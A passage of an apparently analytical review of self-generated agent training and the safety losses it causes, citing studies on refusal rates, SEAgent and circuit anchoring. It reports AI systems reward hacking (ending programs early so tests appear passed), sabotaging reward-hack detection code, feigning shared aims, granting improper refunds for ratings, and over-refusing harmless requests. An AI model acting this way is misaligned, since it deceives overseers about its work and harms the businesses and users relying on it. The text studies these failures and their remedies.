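Even a customer's rating can omit part of the intended objective. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent that kept a memory of past conversations and the ratings they earned. Its behaviour on ten test requests stayed stable until some time after round 50, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it was treating refunds as a way to earn high ratings, and its rate of unsafe responses jumped. The ratings correctly recorded the customers' satisfaction but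 not the shop's losses. The agent's weights never changed, so this example concerns the choice of reward rather than training on self-generated tasks.

### How the cases for stopping drop out

Self-generated tasks can omit these constraints. The argument below is inferred from how the systems work, not measured. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, and the generator writes a task in which a customer wants to return a skateboard after 31 days.

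1. The generator writes a verifier that checks whether the skateboard is marked for return.
2. If the return tool enforces the time limit, no example solution can pass, and the feasibility filter discards the task. If the tool doesn't enforce it, the task survives and rewards the agent for breaking the rule.
3. Either way, training never includes the version of the task in which declining earns the reward. That version has a weight of zero in $p_{\text{train}}$ and contributes nothing to the gradient.
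4. In the tasks that remain, stopping earns nothing. Suppose five of eight attempts complete a return, two fail through mistakes, and one stops to confirm the refund method. With GRPO, the successes have an advantage of +0.77 and the other three have −1.29. The careful attempt gets the same penalty as the botched ones.
5. The same weights handle requests that the agent should decline, so a habit of not stopping may spread to them.

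The argument applies only to generators that reward nothing but completion. These don't reward questions that only check permission or confirm a step the agent can't undo, but they do reward questions the agent must ask to finish the task. Zhou and colleagues' shop agents, for example, learned to ask for an email address and postcode because they couldn't open an account without them.

Step 5 is the least certain. Training that never includes forbidden requests might not change how the agent handles them. The lack of shared support means only that nothing in the training objective protects that behavior. Experiments are needed to determine whether the habit spreads to these requests.

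### Safety before and after self-generated training

Absolute Zero is a good test case because its Python puzzles all have answers and never call for a refusal. Shao, Ren and colleagues compared four of its published models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to the Qwen2.5 models they started from. For each model before and after self-play, the table gives the percentage of safe responses on HarmBench (400 harmful requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (about 21,000), and the percentage of refusals on RedCode-Gen (160 requests for malicious code).

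| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Base, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All fourteen safety figures fell. Some drops could be due to chance on their own, such as the smaller base model's loss of eight safe responses out of 300 on HEx-PHI. The drops on SALAD-Bench are too large to be due to chance, given the benchmark's size. When the researchers ran the self-play themselves for 200 steps and tested two models every ten steps, safety on HarmBench declined gradually.

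The largest change was in refusals to write malicious code, which fell from 50 out of 160 to one for the smaller Coder model. This fits the inference well, because the model had practised a coding format in which it could earn a reward only by producing an answer. The other results are harder to interpret. On HEx-PHI, for example, a response counts as unsafe only if it fully carries out the harmful request, so a model that becomes more competent can appear less safe. The starting models also weren't finished assistants with full safety training.

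In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) partly replicate this result without that last weakness. They started from three small models that developers had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They trained each model for 500 steps with Absolute Zero's method and, separately, with EVOL-RL, which trains on mathematics without labelled answers. The refusal rate on 520 harmful requests fell from 96–99% to roughly 70–75%, mostly in the first 200 steps. Under EVOL-RL, Qwen3-4B fell from 99.0% to 69.9%, Gemma-2-2B from 98.7% to 75.4%, and Llama-3.2-1B from 96.2% to 72.1%.

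Agents that act in an environment also became less safe. SEAgent learns to operate a computer from tasks that a curriculum generator makes steadily harder. On 140 risky computer tasks, Shao, Ren and colleagues found that SEAgent's rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% before training to 55.3% afterwards. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% in the scenario with phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% in the one with CAPTCHA tests. Each scenario had only about 14 tasks, so the overall rate is more reliable than the rate for either scenario. After training, the agent carried out some harmful instructions that it had explicitly refused before. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model also became less safe on a benchmark of 2,000 agent cases after training on generated environments and planning tasks.

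These results show that safety often declines during self-generated training, but they don't show that leaving out stopping cases causes the decline. Liu, Fu and Ho cite earlier findings that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety training. Safety can even decline when there are no self-written tasks and the model's weights don't change. After Shao, Ren and colleagues gave a 480-billion-parameter coding model a memory of strategies from 50 real software problems, its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that reusing experience from harmless web and household tasks made every model it tested more vulnerable to attack.

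In *SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for self-evolving agents, agents completed 340 of 720 tasks after changing themselves, up from 257 before, but their safety failures rose from 833 to 1,105 in 3,435 attempts. The benchmark searches for situations in which self-improvement leads to harm, and according to the paper, the cases it found may not be representative. The results are therefore evidence that agents can become less safe as they become more useful, but they don't show how often this happens.

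To isolate the effect of self-generated tasks, a developer would have to train copies of one model for the same number of steps on human-written tasks, on generated tasks, and on generated tasks that include cases where the agent should stop. If refusals fell equally in the first two copies and only slightly in the third, the likely cause would be the missing cases, and it would not matter whether a human or the model wrote the tasks. Neither Shao, Ren and colleagues nor Liu, Fu and Ho made this comparison.

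Absolute Zero (Zhao et al.) reports a different warning sign. During self-play, Llama-3.1-8B sometimes produced worrying reasoning, which the paper calls an "uh-oh moment". In the paper's example, the model planned a Python function whose output would be very hard to predict, and wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. The paper concludes that such training still needs oversight. The example is weak evidence of a harmful goal, because the model had been assigned to write hard puzzles, and one transcript doesn't show how common such reasoning was or whether it affected what the model did elsewhere.

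### When a model learns to cheat

The omissions described so far can occur even with perfectly accurate rewards, but inaccurate rewards may do wider damage. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) studied reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in the prompt. One way was to end the program early with a signal that made the tests appear to have passed. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real coding environments that they knew to be vulnerable.

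The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in tests that had nothing to do with passing programming tasks. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

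Three countermeasures helped. Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour. Safety training worked when the prompts were varied, but with only ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chats and not in agent tasks. The third, "inoculation prompting", told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests that the harm came less from the cheating than from learning to do something the model had reason to think was forbidden.

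Anthropic's environments were not self-generated, and the researchers had deliberately told the model about the cheats. The 12% figure therefore doesn't show how often a shop agent trained on its own tasks would commit sabotage. But the risk from false positives still applies, because a generator that writes lenient verifiers creates the same opportunity to earn rewards by cheating, perhaps more often, since no person reviews each verifier. It is unclear whether the wider effects would follow. A small model may exploit a lenient verifier by accident, without representing this as cheating. Absolute Zero gives little opportunity for this kind of cheating because Python computes the answers, so its loss of refusals probably has another cause.

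### Putting the missing cases back

A generator can also write tasks in which the right response is to stop. For example, it could write two versions of the skateboard request, with a verifier that requires a return on day 29 and an explained refusal on day 31. An agent that always complied or always refused would succeed at half of these tasks, so only an agent that checked the date could do better. The verifier would have to read the agent's message as well as the database, and the generator would need the shop's rules, which the database may not contain.

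*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) applies self-play directly to safety. It trains a model against attacks generated within the loop and revisits earlier attempts that earned low rewards, so that the model learns from its past weaknesses. The method shows that self-play can train refusals. However, resisting attacks is a narrower skill than knowing when an honest customer's request needs a follow-up question, and success at one wouldn't establish success at the other.

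Developers can also constrain the generator with written preferences or examples, and there is decent evidence that these change what it writes. Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 queries per condition and scored their variety by estimating the effective number of distinct kinds. Without examples, the four models scored 12 at most, and each favoured different kinds of query. When prompts drew on a set of 175 example instructions, the score was 29, and the queries moved closer to the examples. A few dozen examples of justified refusals might therefore bring such cases into training. But the experiment didn't measure safety, and the preferences Zhai and colleagues gave AgentEvolver concerned style and difficulty, not when to stop. Yu and colleagues also warn that self-play can amplify biases in its starting examples without immediately affecting benchmark scores, so a poor selection might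 go unnoticed.

Shao, Ren and colleagues gave the smaller base model ordinary safety training after self-play. Its safe responses on HarmBench rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before self-play. This restored 13 of the 18 safe responses lost, and the remaining difference of five out of 400 could be chance. However, this model had lost the least on HarmBench, and the Anthropic results suggest that chat-style training may not repair an agent's behaviour in longer tasks.

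Liu, Fu and Ho compared two ways to protect safety while self-play is still under way. One adds a reward from a separate model that penalises harmful outputs. It reduced the loss of refusals, but also the gains in ability. The other, *circuit anchoring*, works on the model's internal activity. A transcoder, a small network that re-expresses a layer's computation as a long list of features, helps to identify the 1–2% of features that contribute most to refusals. Training then subtracts a penalty for changes in those features:

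$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\big(g_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,g_{\text{anchor}}\big)$$

Here $g_{\text{task}}$ is the usual update direction, $g_{\text{anchor}}$ is the direction in which the protected features move furthest from their original activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. The refusal rate stayed above 95%, and the models improved about as much as they did without protection. The result also held for a 9-billion-parameter model and for runs of up to 5,000 steps.

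The paper gives the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. When it tested different values on the Llama model, refusals reached only about 90% at 0.5, so 0.8 seems more likely. At 0.8, the model refused up to 18% of harmless requests, which would be a serious fault in a shop. Switching off the protected features entirely in the Llama model lowered refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%, so about half the refusals must have depended on something the penalty doesn't protect.

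All of these remedies have been easier to test on refusals than on the rest of the intended objective, because a list of harmful requests is simple to write and score. Staying within permissions and avoiding side effects are harder to test because what counts as a violation depends on the environment. A model that refuses to write malware may still change the address on the wrong order.

### When users respond to the agent

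What users ask for can change because the agent has changed. Customers who find that an agent can handle complicated requests may stop telephoning the shop about them. Cai and colleagues define a task distribution for each agent, the one that results once users have adjusted to it. Write $p_A$ for the distribution under the current agent $A$ and $p_B$ for the distribution under its proposed successor $B$. There are then two measures of improvement:

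$$I_{\text{same}}=\sum_g p_A(g)\,\big(V_B(g)-V_A(g)\big)$$

$$I_{\text{response}}=\sum_g p_B(g)\,V_B(g)-\sum_g p_A(g)\,V_A(g)$$

$I_{\text{same}}$ compares the agents on the tasks users bring to the current agent, while $I_{\text{response}}$ evaluates each agent on the tasks users would bring to it. The measures differ by $\sum_g(p_B(g)-p_A(g))V_B(g)$. Like task mismatch, this difference can't exceed the total variation distance between the two task distributions.

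| Kind of request | Share under A | Share under B | Success of A | Success of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Several changes | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In this invented example, agent B is better than agent A at both kinds of request. On A's tasks, B scores 0.71 and A scores 0.60, so $I_{\text{same}}$ is +0.11. But customers respond by bringing B harder requests. B averages 0.57 on these, so $I_{\text{response}}$ is −0.03. The two measures differ by 0.14, which is well within the limit because the distance between the distributions is 0.4.

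A developer who saw only the falling average might withdraw the better agent. Out of 100 requests, A completes 12 that involve several changes, and B completes 40 such requests. The shop has gained considerably if those customers previously had to wait for a member of staff, but it may be worse off if each failed request leaves an order half changed. $I_{\text{same}}$ is the better measure of whether training improved the agent, while $I_{\text{response}}$ describes the average result after release. Neither includes the harm from violations unless the reward does.

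Only $I_{\text{same}}$ can be measured before release, by giving both agents a sample of current requests, because nobody has yet seen the requests that B would attract. Cai and colleagues therefore need an advance bound on how users will respond to guarantee an improvement after that response. The measured gain must exceed the bound as well as the allowances for error. With a bound of 0.4, the gain of 0.11 would be far too small. Data collected after release shows how users responded, but comes too late for deciding whether to release B. The theory keeps the model's weights fixed, but the two definitions refer only to success rates and task distributions, so they also apply to training that changes the weights.

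Users can also respond to an agent's faults. If customers discover that it grants unreasonable refunds, more of them will ask for refunds, and the target distribution will shift towards requests the agent should decline. A generator that explores the shop's database would then find many completed refunds and might write more tasks that reward granting them.
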